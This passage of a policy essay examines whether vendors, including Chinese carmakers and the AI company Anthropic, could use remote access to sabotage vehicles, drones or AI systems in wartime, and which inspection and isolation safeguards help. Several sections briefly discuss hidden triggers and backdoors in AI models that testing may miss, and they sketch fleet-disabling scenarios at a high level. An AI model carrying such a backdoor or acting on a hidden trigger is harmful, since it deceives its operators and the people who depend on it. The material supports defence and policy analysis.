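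The best argument for the ruling is that an army that wants current AI has to keep getting new models from the vendor, and each one gives the vendor another chance to change how the system behaves. The F-35's mission data creates a similar dependence. But the Pentagon can test a new model and keep the old one if it dislikes the result. Ordinary tests should reveal a model that openly refuses military tasks, though they could easily miss a hidden trigger. That risk exists with any AI vendor, so it is a stronger reason for caution about all of them than for singling out Anthropic. A company planning sabotage would also have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms quietly.

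Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious changes listed beside it. In her view, the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

The ruling could affect far more than AI companies. The National Law Review points out that a software company could now count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it can send updates. The law also covers equipment with embedded information technology, so the Pentagon could plausibly apply the same reasoning to a connected truck from an American manufacturer. Almost every vendor with ongoing access to its products would qualify, so the label is a poor guide to which vendors are dangerous.

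### The California ruling and the appeal

The California court had struck down the other designation on 27 August. That designation relied on a law passed with foreign sabotage in mind, which requires a risk that "an adversary" will subvert a system. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The judge found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

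The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because the law before them did not require a bad motive. But they disagreed with her about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. They thought it was because the contract talks had failed, not because of anything the company said in public. Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model already in military use.

One designation remains in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the designation still in force does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

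On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

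## When a government would give the order, and what it would gain

A Chinese carmaker ordered to stop its customers' vehicles would have much less chance of refusing than Anthropic, which refused a demand from the US government, sued and won part of its case. Lawyers disagree, though, about what Chinese law requires.

### What Chinese law requires

Foreign officials usually cite Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 17 lets their staff requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted.

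The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and lets companies report abuses of power. But Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, found no provision that expressly allows a company to refuse a demand, and no procedure for suspending an improper one.

This law is a poor basis for an order to stop buses, because Articles 2 and 11 describe intelligence work as gathering and processing information that helps the state make decisions and counter threats. That description covers a car's location data but not sabotage. An agency could still stretch the term, since, as Tanner points out, the law never defines it precisely. In wartime the government would probably rely instead on the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which obliges organisations to carry out mobilisation tasks and to hand over civilian resources that the state requisitions.

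Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has faced the same question about its network equipment. Its law firm, Zhong Lun, told the Financial Times that China's intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities". Zhong Lun's managing partner is a deputy Communist Party secretary, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*. Wang Congwei, a partner at another Beijing firm, said Huawei could not refuse to cooperate. *Lawfare by proxy* also reports that China's foreign ministry has said Chinese institutions do not require backdoors. Even if the ministry is right, a vendor with standing access can carry out an order without one.

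The exact wording of Chinese law probably matters less than who could enforce it against the state. Pieke, Sprick and Ahl (2026) conclude that the law serves the party's will rather than constraining it, and that party commissions direct the courts. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, similarly argues that the state's power and long-standing custom, rather than any one statute, make it hard for companies to resist.

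Scholars also disagree about which companies the intelligence law covers. A draft listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final version mentions only "organisations". Tanner reads the change as a concession that may bring foreign businesses little relief. Carlsson thinks that the drafters chose the broader word to leave nobody out, and that the law can apply to a Chinese parent company's foreign subsidiaries. If she is right, moving a carmaker's servers to a subsidiary in Germany would not put them beyond Beijing's legal reach.

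Other Chinese laws add less than people sometimes suppose. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023, English translation) requires telecoms and internet companies to help with espionage investigations, which is very different from requiring them to commit sabotage. The Data Security Law of 2021 could matter more after an attack, because it bars companies from giving data to foreign authorities without official approval (Chander, 2026, *The National Security Internet*). A Norwegian investigator who wanted a carmaker's server records to find out who had stopped a fleet might need Beijing's permission.

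Chinese law can also affect vendors based elsewhere. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that the law may compel Chinese citizens working for American companies in China to assist China's intelligence services. An American carmaker would face this risk if its staff in Shanghai could sign software for cars abroad.

### Other governments' powers

Other governments have some of the same powers. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) describes the Chinese law as partly catching up with structures that other states built decades ago. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel communications providers to help agencies monitor foreigners abroad. That power covers data, and an order to change a product is harder to obtain.

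In 2016, at the FBI's request, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone, and to sign it with Apple's key. Apple refused and publicly challenged the order. The FBI withdrew its request after it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether a government can make a vendor sign software for use against the vendor's own customer.

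Britain can act more quietly, because its Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers serve secret notices requiring communications companies to maintain certain technical capabilities. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption in Britain after reportedly receiving such a notice.

European governments worry about the US government's powers much as Americans worry about China's. France's cybersecurity agency requires the companies that supply certain sensitive cloud services to be immune from non-EU law. Chander calls this demand "immunity from foreign jurisdiction" and finds versions of it in American, Chinese and European policy.

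The main difference is that an American vendor can make many government demands public and ask an independent judge to block them. This takes time, and it might do little to protect a foreign bus company on the first night of a war if the vendor agreed with its government or received a secret order.

### Teslas at the airport

China has the same fear about foreign cars. According to Uznańska, the Standardization Administration of China wrote that foreign brands had brought "potential and incalculable security risks" to the country. In August 2023, a notice in the car park of Yueyang's airport described the area as confidential and barred Teslas. Staff explained that a parked Tesla can film its surroundings after the owner leaves.

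Teslas faced similar informal restrictions near government offices, military sites and places that Xi Jinping was due to visit. Tesla opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store its Chinese data locally, but the restrictions continued. In April 2024 the Model 3 and Model Y, which Tesla builds in Shanghai, passed an official data security test. Tesla said it had sought the certificate so that its cars could enter more of these places.

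The test now has five parts, all concerning personal data. For example, a car must detect and obscure at least 90% of the faces and number plates its cameras record. No part checks whether the manufacturer could stop the car. Chinese officials know about that danger, since a document from the city of Shenzhen warns of connected vehicles "being taken over". They may worry less about Tesla because its factory and many of its staff are in China, where the government can put pressure on the company.

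Other armed forces now treat Chinese cars much the same way. Mehr News' *اتهام جاسوسی و تهدید زیرساختهای نظامی به خودروهای هوشمند چانگان و BYD* reports that the US air base at Kadena in Japan banned BYD vehicles, including taxis and contractors' vans, on 26 October 2026. The base called the risk unacceptable but published no technical details. These bans show that governments on both sides take the threat seriously, but they are not evidence that either side plans to carry it out.

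### The first hours

A government planning a war would gain the most from a vendor's access at the start of the war, before the defender's mobile operators cut the vendor's connection.

The closest precedent is the attack on the American company Viasat's satellite internet service, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Attackers broke into the service's management network and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia.

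The Viasat attack is good evidence that an invader will sabotage civilian equipment through the equipment's normal management channel if that might help on the first day. It is weaker evidence that such sabotage gains the invader much, because Ukraine had other ways to communicate and received its first Starlink terminals within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

Stopped vehicles could delay a mobilisation, when reservists, fuel and ammunition all need the roads at once. The value of the delay depends on how much time the defender has. A one-hour delay hardly matters to an army with two days to reach its positions, but it uses up a sixth of the time available to a unit with six hours.

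The attacker would also have to time the sabotage carefully. Disabling thousands of vehicles before the first missiles landed would warn the defender. If the attacker waited until several hours after the strikes began, the vendor might have lost its connection to the vehicles.

### Threatening a third country

Writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Joseph Webster and Tony Jing argue that China could use this access against a country without going to war with it. In a crisis over Taiwan, they say, Beijing could implicitly threaten to disable part of that country's vehicle fleet and paralyse its economy. The aim might be to keep the country from joining sanctions or opening its ports to the US Navy.

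They cite Yutong's buses as proof that the danger is real and write that Norway and Denmark found a "backdoor" in them, but Ruter found only a maintenance connection. The word "paralyse" also seems too strong for private cars, because few cars on Europe's roads are Chinese. A threat to one capital's buses, such as Copenhagen's, is more plausible.

The best reason to take this argument seriously is that a threat can work even if no one carries it out. Beijing could remind a government of its "dependence on Chinese technology" without mentioning buses, and leave ministers to infer the threat. A government that thought there was a one-in-ten chance of losing its capital's buses might cancel a naval visit, but it would probably not leave an alliance.

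But the threat gives the target time to respond. Its government could order bus companies to remove SIM cards, or tell mobile operators to block the vendor's servers. It might also doubt that China would stop the cars of a country still buying them. China has other threats that it can carry out openly and then withdraw. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within about two months some European car-parts factories halted production. Beijing could describe this as export policy, an explanation that would not hold up for long if it disabled a bus fleet.

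### Volt Typhoon

The most direct evidence that China is preparing to disrupt civilian services in a war comes from Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group, which they said worked for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt equipment in a crisis, rather than mainly spying. China denies any involvement, though *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

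If the agencies are right, China was willing to prepare this kind of attack, but that does not show that it has asked a carmaker to help. Volt Typhoon had to break in, and a company that discovers the hackers can remove them. A vendor's access is legal, and it often continues after buyers discover it because they can rarely afford to replace the vehicles. Canberra, for example, kept all its Yutong buses after two investigations.

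Volt Typhoon's access would probably be more useful in a war. Cutting the power to a port stops its cranes, and a blackout turns off traffic lights and bus chargers. A state that could do this might not think it worth involving a carmaker's staff, any of whom could leak the plan. Chander similarly criticizes bans based on ownership, arguing that foreign intelligence services can often hack a company without owning or controlling it.

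### Saving the access for a war

Using the access would expose it, and the victim would then shut it off. An attacker therefore has to decide whether the present crisis is important enough to justify losing the access.

Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, then at the University of Michigan, modelled this choice for cyberweapons in 2014. A simplified version needs three numbers. Let p be the chance that unused access survives another year, h the yearly chance of a major war, and W the value of having the access in that war. The value of waiting is then

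V = p · h · W / (1 − p · (1 − h))

Suppose that using the access in a minor crisis is worth 1 unit to the attacker but destroys the access. Using it in a major war would be worth 10 units, and such a war has a 5% chance of starting each year. If unused access has a 90% chance of surviving each year, waiting is worth about 3.1 units, so the attacker should wait. If the chance of survival is only 50%, waiting is worth about 0.5 units, and the attacker does better by using the access now.

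The numbers are invented, but the result is useful to a defender. The one-time-use argument explains why a patient government would leave the access alone in peacetime, but that restraint offers little protection on the first day of the war for which the government was saving it. By the same argument, a country in a crisis probably should not announce that it will disconnect its buses next month, because the attacker would then have a reason to use the access before losing it.

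Stopping vehicles would also end any spying through them, so an army that could see the data they collect might prefer to leave them running. Mehr News, citing the magazine *The National Interest*, reports that Norwegian Home Guard soldiers examined rented cars from the Chinese maker Changan in September 2026. The cars had stored pictures of people entering and leaving, the routes they had driven and access codes to military sites. Norwegian officials do not know where the information might have gone.

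### Customers, retaliation and neutral countries

Chinese brands' European sales in the first ten months of 2026 were worth more than €31 billion, assuming €25,000 per car. Chinese makers of zero-emission vehicles also invested about $16 billion abroad in 2024, more than at home, according to Webster and Jing, who cite Rhodium Group. Foreign governments could seize some of that property. Chinese companies have already lost some trust because of the intelligence law, as The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues, but a single confirmed act of sabotage would hurt their sales far more.

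Once a war has begun, commercial losses would probably matter little in the enemy's market, which sanctions would close anyway. They would matter much more in neutral countries, the case that Webster and Jing worry about. If China fought over Taiwan while Europe stayed out, stopping cars in Europe could close that market to China and push Europe into the war. Even an attack limited to Taiwan or Japan would frighten buyers in Brazil.

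Deaths would make retaliation more likely. Webster and Jing want democracies to build offensive means to respond "symmetrically and proportionately". An American order to stop Teslas in China would be the obvious equivalent, but it would damage an American company, and an American court might block it. The victim would more likely retaliate in some other way, which the attacker would find harder to predict.

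Vendors can target more precisely than most hackers because they can identify each vehicle and often know where it is. They could spare a neutral country, but it would be harder to spare a nurse or a Chinese diplomat whose car was in a targeted district. Sabotage can also accidentally cause harm beyond its target. The attack on Viasat's modems cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was not at war.

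### The opening day of a regional war

A hypothetical country has 3 million cars, of which 90,000 come from a hostile neighbour's carmakers. Its capital has 600 buses, 400 of them from one of the neighbour's companies, and 200 robotaxis that run on the neighbour's software. The car share is close to Norway's upper limit for Chinese cars, and the bus share is close to Copenhagen's figure. The neighbour attacks at dawn, when most vehicles are parked.

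If the attacker can block two-thirds of its cars from starting, and three-quarters of those receive the command, it disables 45,000 cars, or 1.5% of the total. If 20,000 reservists planned to travel in their own cars, about 300 of them would need other transport. If a similar command reaches 90% of the buses it can disable, the capital loses 360 of its 600 buses.

For a takeover, the attacker installs altered driving software that sends the robotaxis in pairs to 100 two-lane roads and bridges, where each pair stops side by side. If each car has a 50% chance of stopping in the right place, each pair has a 25% chance of blocking its route, so about 25 of the 100 close.

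| | Blocking private cars | Disabling buses | Taking over robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | About 300 reservists delayed | 60% of the capital's buses lost | About 25 chosen roads closed |
| Duration | Until owners find other transport | Hours, or weeks if the software is ruined | About half an hour per road with a tow truck nearby |
| Reliability | Fair, but needs a command for each model | Good, with one vendor and a few depots | Poor |
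| Risk to the attacker | Lost export markets | Lost export markets | Exposure before the war; deaths and retaliation |

Takeover achieves the most per vehicle because the attacker chooses the roads, but it is also risky. Although the calculation treats each car as independent, they all run the same software, so one mistake could make nearly every pair fail. The vendor can rehearse a shutdown on an identical bus at home, but it would have to test a takeover on the enemy's streets or a good copy of them. The altered software would also have to be in the cars before dawn, and an engineer who noticed it could give away the invasion.

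Disabling vehicles is easier to pass off as a fault. Baidu left the Wuhan stoppage unexplained for months, and an attacker needs only a few hours of confusion. But nobody would believe that several brands had failed by accident during an invasion, so the attacker might disable only the buses.

On these assumptions, disabling the buses is a better choice for most attackers than taking them over. The military gain is still modest, because armies seldom depend on city buses, and a missile can close a bridge for months. A takeover would make sense only if closing a few bridges for half an hour mattered a great deal. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cars as Military Threats*, an opinion piece, describes a scenario in which an enemy directs hundreds of thousands of vehicles as projectiles. That would require that many self-driving cars and hostile software that worked in all of them.

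### Civilian vehicles in the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has ratified, forbids attacks on civilian objects. A private car or a city bus is normally civilian, but a bus that carries soldiers to the front can become a lawful target. Commanders must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. An order to stop every car of one brand would be hard to defend because it would not distinguish soldiers' cars from those of civilians such as doctors.

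Driving a car into a crowd is plainly unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether disabling a vehicle counts as an "attack". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that a loss of function counts as damage if someone has to replace physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view, under which disabling an object can be an attack even if nothing breaks. Disabling a bus so that it needs a new control unit would qualify under both views, while preventing a car from starting for one morning might qualify only under the second.

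The rules also put the vendor at risk. Engineers who sent such a command could lose their protection as civilians while doing so, and the company's update servers could become a lawful military target.

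## Inspection, isolation and local control

A vendor's access is most useful in the first hours of a war, so a bus company or an army needs its safeguards in place before then. These range in difficulty from removing a SIM card to building the vehicle's software from source code, which few operators could do today.

### Removing the SIM card

Without a SIM card, the telematics unit cannot log on to a mobile network, so the vendor cannot use that network to send commands or updates. After the Norwegian test, Bus-News reported that Ruter could disconnect a bus immediately by removing this one card. Yutong says the bus drives normally without it, according to Nahverkehrspraxis.

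One of the testers has since disputed that isolating a vehicle is so simple. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, write that nobody demonstrated removing the SIM card during Ruter's test. The specialists only suggested isolating the whole communication module. Further tests in autumn 2026 were due to examine the question. Breivik and Tjomsland also point out that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can affect a vehicle, and that a manufacturer can hide an eSIM, a SIM built into a chip, among the electronics.

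Ruter's buses have more than one connection. Ruter first said that their cameras were not on the internet, but its *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says that they send pictures to the bus operators through a retrofitted system. The testers' slides, Indstøy and Tjomsland's *Lion Cage*, show that this applies to the interior cameras and that the exterior ones are isolated. Nothing suggests that the camera system reaches the battery or motor, but removing Yutong's card would presumably leave part of the bus online.

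Removing the card probably closes the route that Ruter found. An operator could then check the bus by parking it in a shielded room and listening for transmissions, although this would miss a device that only receives.

If a mechanic needs 15 minutes per bus, ten mechanics need 7.5 hours, most of a working day, for 300 buses. An operator that began on the first morning of a war would probably finish too late. Bussmagasinet reports that EY's review for Movia lists removing the SIM card as one way to disconnect functions when the threat rises, but that helps only if operators act on an early warning.

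Private owners lose more by disconnecting a car's telematics unit. In Europe, that unit usually also makes the automatic emergency call after a crash, which the EU has required in new car models since 2018.

### What a disconnected vehicle misses

Operators have good reasons to want the vendor's link. Breivik and Tjomsland list maintenance data that lets mechanics replace parts before they fail, passenger apps, and quick software repairs without a trip to the workshop. A disconnected vehicle also misses security fixes, such as the over-the-air update that BYD plans for its Shark 6 pickup.

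This loss is limited because disconnection also puts many flaws out of reach. An intruder cannot exploit a weakness in a mobile link that no longer works. Flaws in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or charging socket still need fixing, since somebody near the bus could use them.

A bus company can install most fixes by cable, as Canberra and Singapore do. If 300 buses need four updates a year and each update takes an hour, the work takes 1,200 hours, less than one full-time mechanic works in a year. Private cars have no depot, and many owners would never bring them in, while robotaxis cannot work without a connection.

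Installing updates in a workshop stops the vendor from choosing when they are installed, but the software still comes from the vendor. A hostile update set to activate on a certain date works just as well if a mechanic installs it by cable.

### Letting data out but no commands in

A one-way gateway lets maintenance data out and blocks everything coming in. The strictest form is a data diode, in which a light source on one side faces a sensor on the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. Similarly, a telematics unit whose transmitting wire is left unconnected can read the messages on a vehicle's CAN bus but cannot add any.

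This blocks remote commands and over-the-air updates to the battery, motor and brakes, even if they are signed with the vendor's key. The vendor can still see where the vehicle is.

The parts are cheap, but somebody has to modify every vehicle, and the vendor may refuse to honour the warranty. Remote diagnosis also gets worse, because a mechanic's diagnostic tool normally sends a request to a control unit and waits for the reply, whereas a one-way link carries only what the units broadcast unprompted.

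Older buses already have some of this separation. Indstøy and Tjomsland found that the critical systems of Ruter's 2022 VDL bus were effectively isolated, and concluded that nobody could use its connection as a kill switch. They expect isolation to become impossible in future buses because cameras, driver assistance and controls will be so closely integrated. A manufacturer might still achieve it by designing the separation in from the start, but an operator trying to add a gateway afterwards probably could not.

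### Holding updates back

Ruter has chosen less drastic controls than a full one-way gateway. By June 2026 it had introduced mechanisms to monitor and delay signals before they reach the Yutong buses. It was still developing firewalls, which pass permitted messages and drop the rest, and it planned to test more vehicles that year. A firewall could let battery readings out and fault-code requests in while blocking a command to cut the power. To write the firewall's rules, Ruter's engineers need to know what the messages mean.

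How much of an update Ruter can read is unclear. Ruter says the delay gives it insight into updates before they arrive. Breivik and Tjomsland say the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property, so outsiders cannot freely inspect it. Both statements could be true if Ruter can see when an update arrives, how large it is and where it came from, but not what it would change.

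Delaying an update is useful even if nobody can read its code. Ruter could install it on five buses and run them for a week before releasing it to the rest. A crude update that ruined the control software would then disable five buses instead of 300. The trial would not catch an update set to trigger on a later date, and it would leave the other 295 buses without any new security fixes for an extra week.

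Live commands are harder to guard against. Delaying a shutdown order by ten minutes helps only if someone on duty recognises the order and has the authority to discard it.

### A second signature

A vehicle could refuse any update without valid signatures from both the vendor and the operator. The Uptane framework already divides signing among several keys, so the operator could hold one of them. Neither the vendor nor a thief who stole the vendor's key could then install software alone. Unlike a gateway, the signature check also covers updates that arrive by cable. In a crisis, the operator could block all new updates by withholding its signature.

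The operator has to guard its signing key and keep a spare in another building, because nobody can update the fleet if the key is lost. An operator that signs every update without checking it gains little except the ability to stop signing. A small bus company probably couldn't judge the updates itself, but a national laboratory could test them and hold the key for many companies.

Carmakers can reasonably object to requiring the operator's signature on software, because they are responsible for the vehicle's safety and would not want a customer to block an urgent repair. They also write the code that checks the signatures, so an inspector can confirm that a bus rejects a package signed only by the vendor, but cannot easily rule out a hidden exception. A second signature on software also does not stop commands that the vehicle already accepts, unless those need the operator's approval too.

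### Servers and models on the buyer's premises

Robotaxis and drones with user accounts depend on servers, so a buyer who wants control has to run the servers itself. The dispatch system, maps and accounts would sit in the buyer's data centre, and the vehicles would accept commands only from there. The vendor could then neither redirect nor strand the fleet. Similarly, Anthropic cannot access the Pentagon's copies of Claude after delivery.

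The buyer also has to replace the vendor's staff. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance desks, and staffing that many around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

Even with local servers, the vendor would still have written the software on them and in the cars. Cutting the vendor's connection for a month in peacetime would show whether that software needs to contact the vendor. Local servers also don't keep a driving or recognition model up to date once the vendor stops supplying new versions.

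### Source code that the buyer can build

In source-code escrow, an independent company stores the vendor's source code and gives it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, usually the vendor's bankruptcy. A contract for wartime would also have to cover the vendor's refusal to provide support, and the escrow company would have to be somewhere the vendor's government could not give it orders.

A buyer who has the source code also needs to know that the vehicles run software built from it. A reproducible build lets the buyer check this by compiling the code with the same tools as the vendor and confirming that the result matches the vendor's software bit for bit. If it does, inspectors can search the source code for hidden functions, and the buyer's engineers can repair the software after a cut-off.

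Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it can be to inspect a vendor's code. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the code in its telecoms equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board could still offer only limited assurance, partly because the staff had trouble confirming that the code they read matched the software in British networks. The staff also found many serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

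Inspected code needs to match the installed software because an attacker can hide the dangerous part outside the code that people read. In 2024 someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers. A script the backdoor needed was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository.

Few vendors will hand over their most valuable code, and a buyer that gets it still needs engineers and a vehicle that accepts software signed with the buyer's key. An army whose drones run the open-source autopilots PX4 or ArduPilot can already read, build and install its own flight software.

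This safeguard mostly does not work for neural networks, because the source code does not contain their weights. To repeat the training, a buyer would need all the original data and a great deal of computing power, and would usually still get slightly different weights. Retraining would probably also reproduce any backdoor planted in the training data.

### A stop that software cannot override

An emergency stop wired directly to the motor's power supply works regardless of the driving computer's commands. It is a good defence against takeover, but it doesn't help against an attacker who wants the vehicle to stop.

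To guard against remote disabling, the operator needs a way to keep the vehicle moving without its main software. In an electric bus, the computer that closes the heavy switches between the battery and the motor also protects the battery from overheating, so a lever that bypassed the computer could start a fire. A second, very simple controller with its own battery protection and a low speed limit would be safer. It would have to be impossible to update remotely, and the manufacturer would need safety approval for a second way of driving the bus.

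For a robotaxi, the equivalent is a locked manual mode that lets a police officer move the car out of traffic. Quadcopters are the hardest case, because no human can balance four rotors by hand. They would need a second flight controller with different software, which might be worthwhile on an expensive surveillance drone but hardly on a small attack drone that flies once.

Manual control is the only safeguard here that still helps after a hidden function has activated, including one inside a neural network. It does not prevent any attack.

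### Lists, firmware and traffic

All of these measures work better if the operator knows what is in the vehicle. Inspectors usually start with a bill of materials, a list of every chip or piece of software and its origin. The list helps them find components with known flaws or banned suppliers. But the vendor writes the list, and may not know what its own suppliers used.

In firmware analysis, inspectors copy the built-in software from the device and search it for passwords, unused commands and connections to unknown servers. They can often find a trigger written in ordinary code, because the program must contain the instruction that checks for it, such as one that compares the clock with a fixed date. Triggers based on location are harder to spot in drones, which also store legitimate lists of coordinates for geofencing. Finding a trigger in a neural network requires different and less reliable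 methods.

Traffic monitoring records what a machine sends and receives. It apparently showed the K3 Scout boat's cameras contacting an address in China. Indstøy and Tjomsland's team spent two and a half years collecting data from Indstøy's own car, a NIO ES8 made in China. The car exchanged data constantly, even when it seemed to be off, and 90% of the data packets went to China. But 70% were heavily encrypted in a protocol the team did not know, so it could not read most of the traffic.

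Encryption alone is not suspicious, because it also protects the car from thieves. A large buyer could ask the vendor for the decryption keys to one test vehicle. Even with those keys, monitoring would miss a function that stayed inactive until a war.

### India's drone tests

India has gone further than most countries in setting out a procedure for such inspections. The defence ministry released a draft framework for testing drones on 25 March 2026, according to The Tribune's *India drafts framework to tackle drone security vulnerabilities amid rising threats*. The framework applies to small military drones such as quadcopters and describes testing as an interim measure until Indian companies can make the critical parts.

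Asianet Newsable reported that vendors must pass 20 tests, ten on hardware and ten on software. These cover eight components:

- the electronic speed controller, which regulates the motors
- the flight controller
- the flight controller's firmware
- the radio unit
- the satellite and inertial navigation module
- the sensors
- the ground data terminal
- the ground control software

In the hardware tests, examiners analyse the chips, inspect the layers of the circuit boards, trace the origin of the design, and check whether the boards encrypt the messages they exchange. They also test whether the drone resists tampering and checks software signatures at start-up (secure boot). The software tests include checks that the drone has unique cryptographic keys, protects its memory, encrypts data in transit and blocks a return to older firmware. Vendors must supply lists of parts and software and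 accept tests that destroy the drone, according to The New Indian Express' *Defence Ministry puts out framework to weed out Chinese parts in drones*.

Many of these tests, such as those for secure boot and old firmware, guard against outsiders rather than the vendor that signs the software. The draft, reproduced in Mall of Aviation's *Drone Testing Framework in India for Security Vulnerabilities*, warns that updates controlled by foreign entities could add unknown ways of collecting and sending data. The chip analysis, circuit-board inspection and attempts to break into the software are more likely to expose a dishonest supplier.

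A model that passes needs a new test only if someone modifies it. If an ordinary firmware update does not count as a modification, a vendor could pass with clean software and replace it a month later. The draft calls for periodic audits after purchase, which would reduce this risk if they cover the new firmware.

Tracing parts is another weak point. The framework states that "foolproof supply chain traceability is not possible", because suppliers reroute and counterfeit components. A government tool for checking hardware lists was discontinued in November 2024. At the time of Asianet Newsable's report, only the Quality Council of India could run all 20 tests.

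The ministry was accepting comments on the draft until 8 April, although Asianet Newsable called the tests compulsory. In August a business newspaper still described the draft as awaiting approval. According to Indian Defense News' *India's Quiet War To Purge Chinese Technology From Its Armoury* (2026), later reports said a final version was ready and would inform future purchasing rules.

### The AASHVAST laboratory

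The Indian Army opened a laboratory in Delhi, called AASHVAST, on 14 August 2026 to check the firmware of its drones for vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *6 high tech Army labs to weed out foreign bugs from drones* (2026) reports that nobody had checked it before, and that at least five more laboratories are planned. An Indian company, QuickPay, developed the software used for the checks.

The software reads the firmware from a flight controller or camera without changing it, in a facility with no outside connection. It looks for hidden passwords, embedded keys and remote-access tools. It is designed to detect about 14 types of vulnerability, including code that makes a drone fail at a certain time or place or end its flight before it reaches the target. It reports the results in plain language so that the technician and the officer who accepts the drone can work from the same document.

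These are sensible things to look for, and an acceptance flight would miss the time and place triggers. The Tribune's *Army sets up lab to detect Chinese components in drones* reports that the laboratory also tests whether a drone accepts only updates approved by its manufacturer, but such a restriction offers no protection from the manufacturer itself.

The laboratory also cannot look inside the chips. A person involved in setting it up told The Indian Express that there was "no mechanism to determine what is embedded within the silicon", and that an invoice shows only where someone bought a part.

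The army does not seem to have published any results, such as how many drones failed or how many planted test flaws the software found, so the software's success and false alarm rates are unknown. A good trial would hide a function in ten of 50 drones, give all 50 to the laboratory and count how many of the ten it caught.

Government inspection may miss parts that army units buy themselves. Army units issued 580 of the 689 government tenders since 2021 that asked for Chinese drones or components, according to a trade association's count in Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026). The association's president, Smit Shah, said that a government laboratory examines whole drones from private manufacturers and rejects any with Chinese parts, but that army units ask for Chinese components by name, mostly for training and assembly, as Khan (2026) reports in *Indian Army buying Chinese-made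 drone components, says DFI president*. A field workshop could therefore install an uninspected flight controller in a drone that had already passed inspection in Delhi.

### AI tools for inspectors

AI tools have made firmware analysis much cheaper. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. They can also translate machine code into a form people can read, and explain what changed between two versions of a program. A bus company that holds an update for a week could use such a comparison to learn what the update does.

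The contest used software whose source code was available. A vehicle's firmware often comes encrypted and without source code, and it runs on unusual chips, so an inspector may have trouble extracting it or running it in a simulator. AI tools do not help with a file that nobody can decrypt, and reading a program does not reveal what a neural network has learned.

Inspection tools are also better suited to finding mistakes than to limiting the power a vendor legitimately holds. When a vendor sends a signed update, the vehicle works as designed, so the tools have no flaw to find. A deliberate backdoor may look like an ordinary programming error, which lets the vendor claim it was a mistake, although the inspector can ask for a repair either way. A vendor can also run the same tools on its own code before delivery and rewrite anything they flag.

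Inspectors should use these tools anyway, because they make it harder to hide something and can check far more code than human specialists can. But outsiders have the same tools, which makes an unpatched vehicle more dangerous than it was a few years ago. Even if an inspector finds 200 flaws in a bus, the operator usually needs the vendor to fix them.

### What certification covers

Manufacturers often answer questions about remote control by citing their certificates. According to Watson's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei den China-Bussen*, Zurich's transport company, which has ordered Yutong buses for 2027, relies on approval under UN Regulation 155 and on penetration tests, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses in open interfaces.

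Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system that identifies and addresses risks, oversees suppliers and monitors vehicles for attacks after they are sold. An authority certifies this system before approving each type of vehicle, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The EU has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024.

Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The manufacturer must record which software each vehicle runs, check whether an update affects an approved function, and protect updates from tampering. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to a working version or a safe state. The manufacturer must also be able to inform the user before an update runs, but the regulation does not give the user a right to refuse it.

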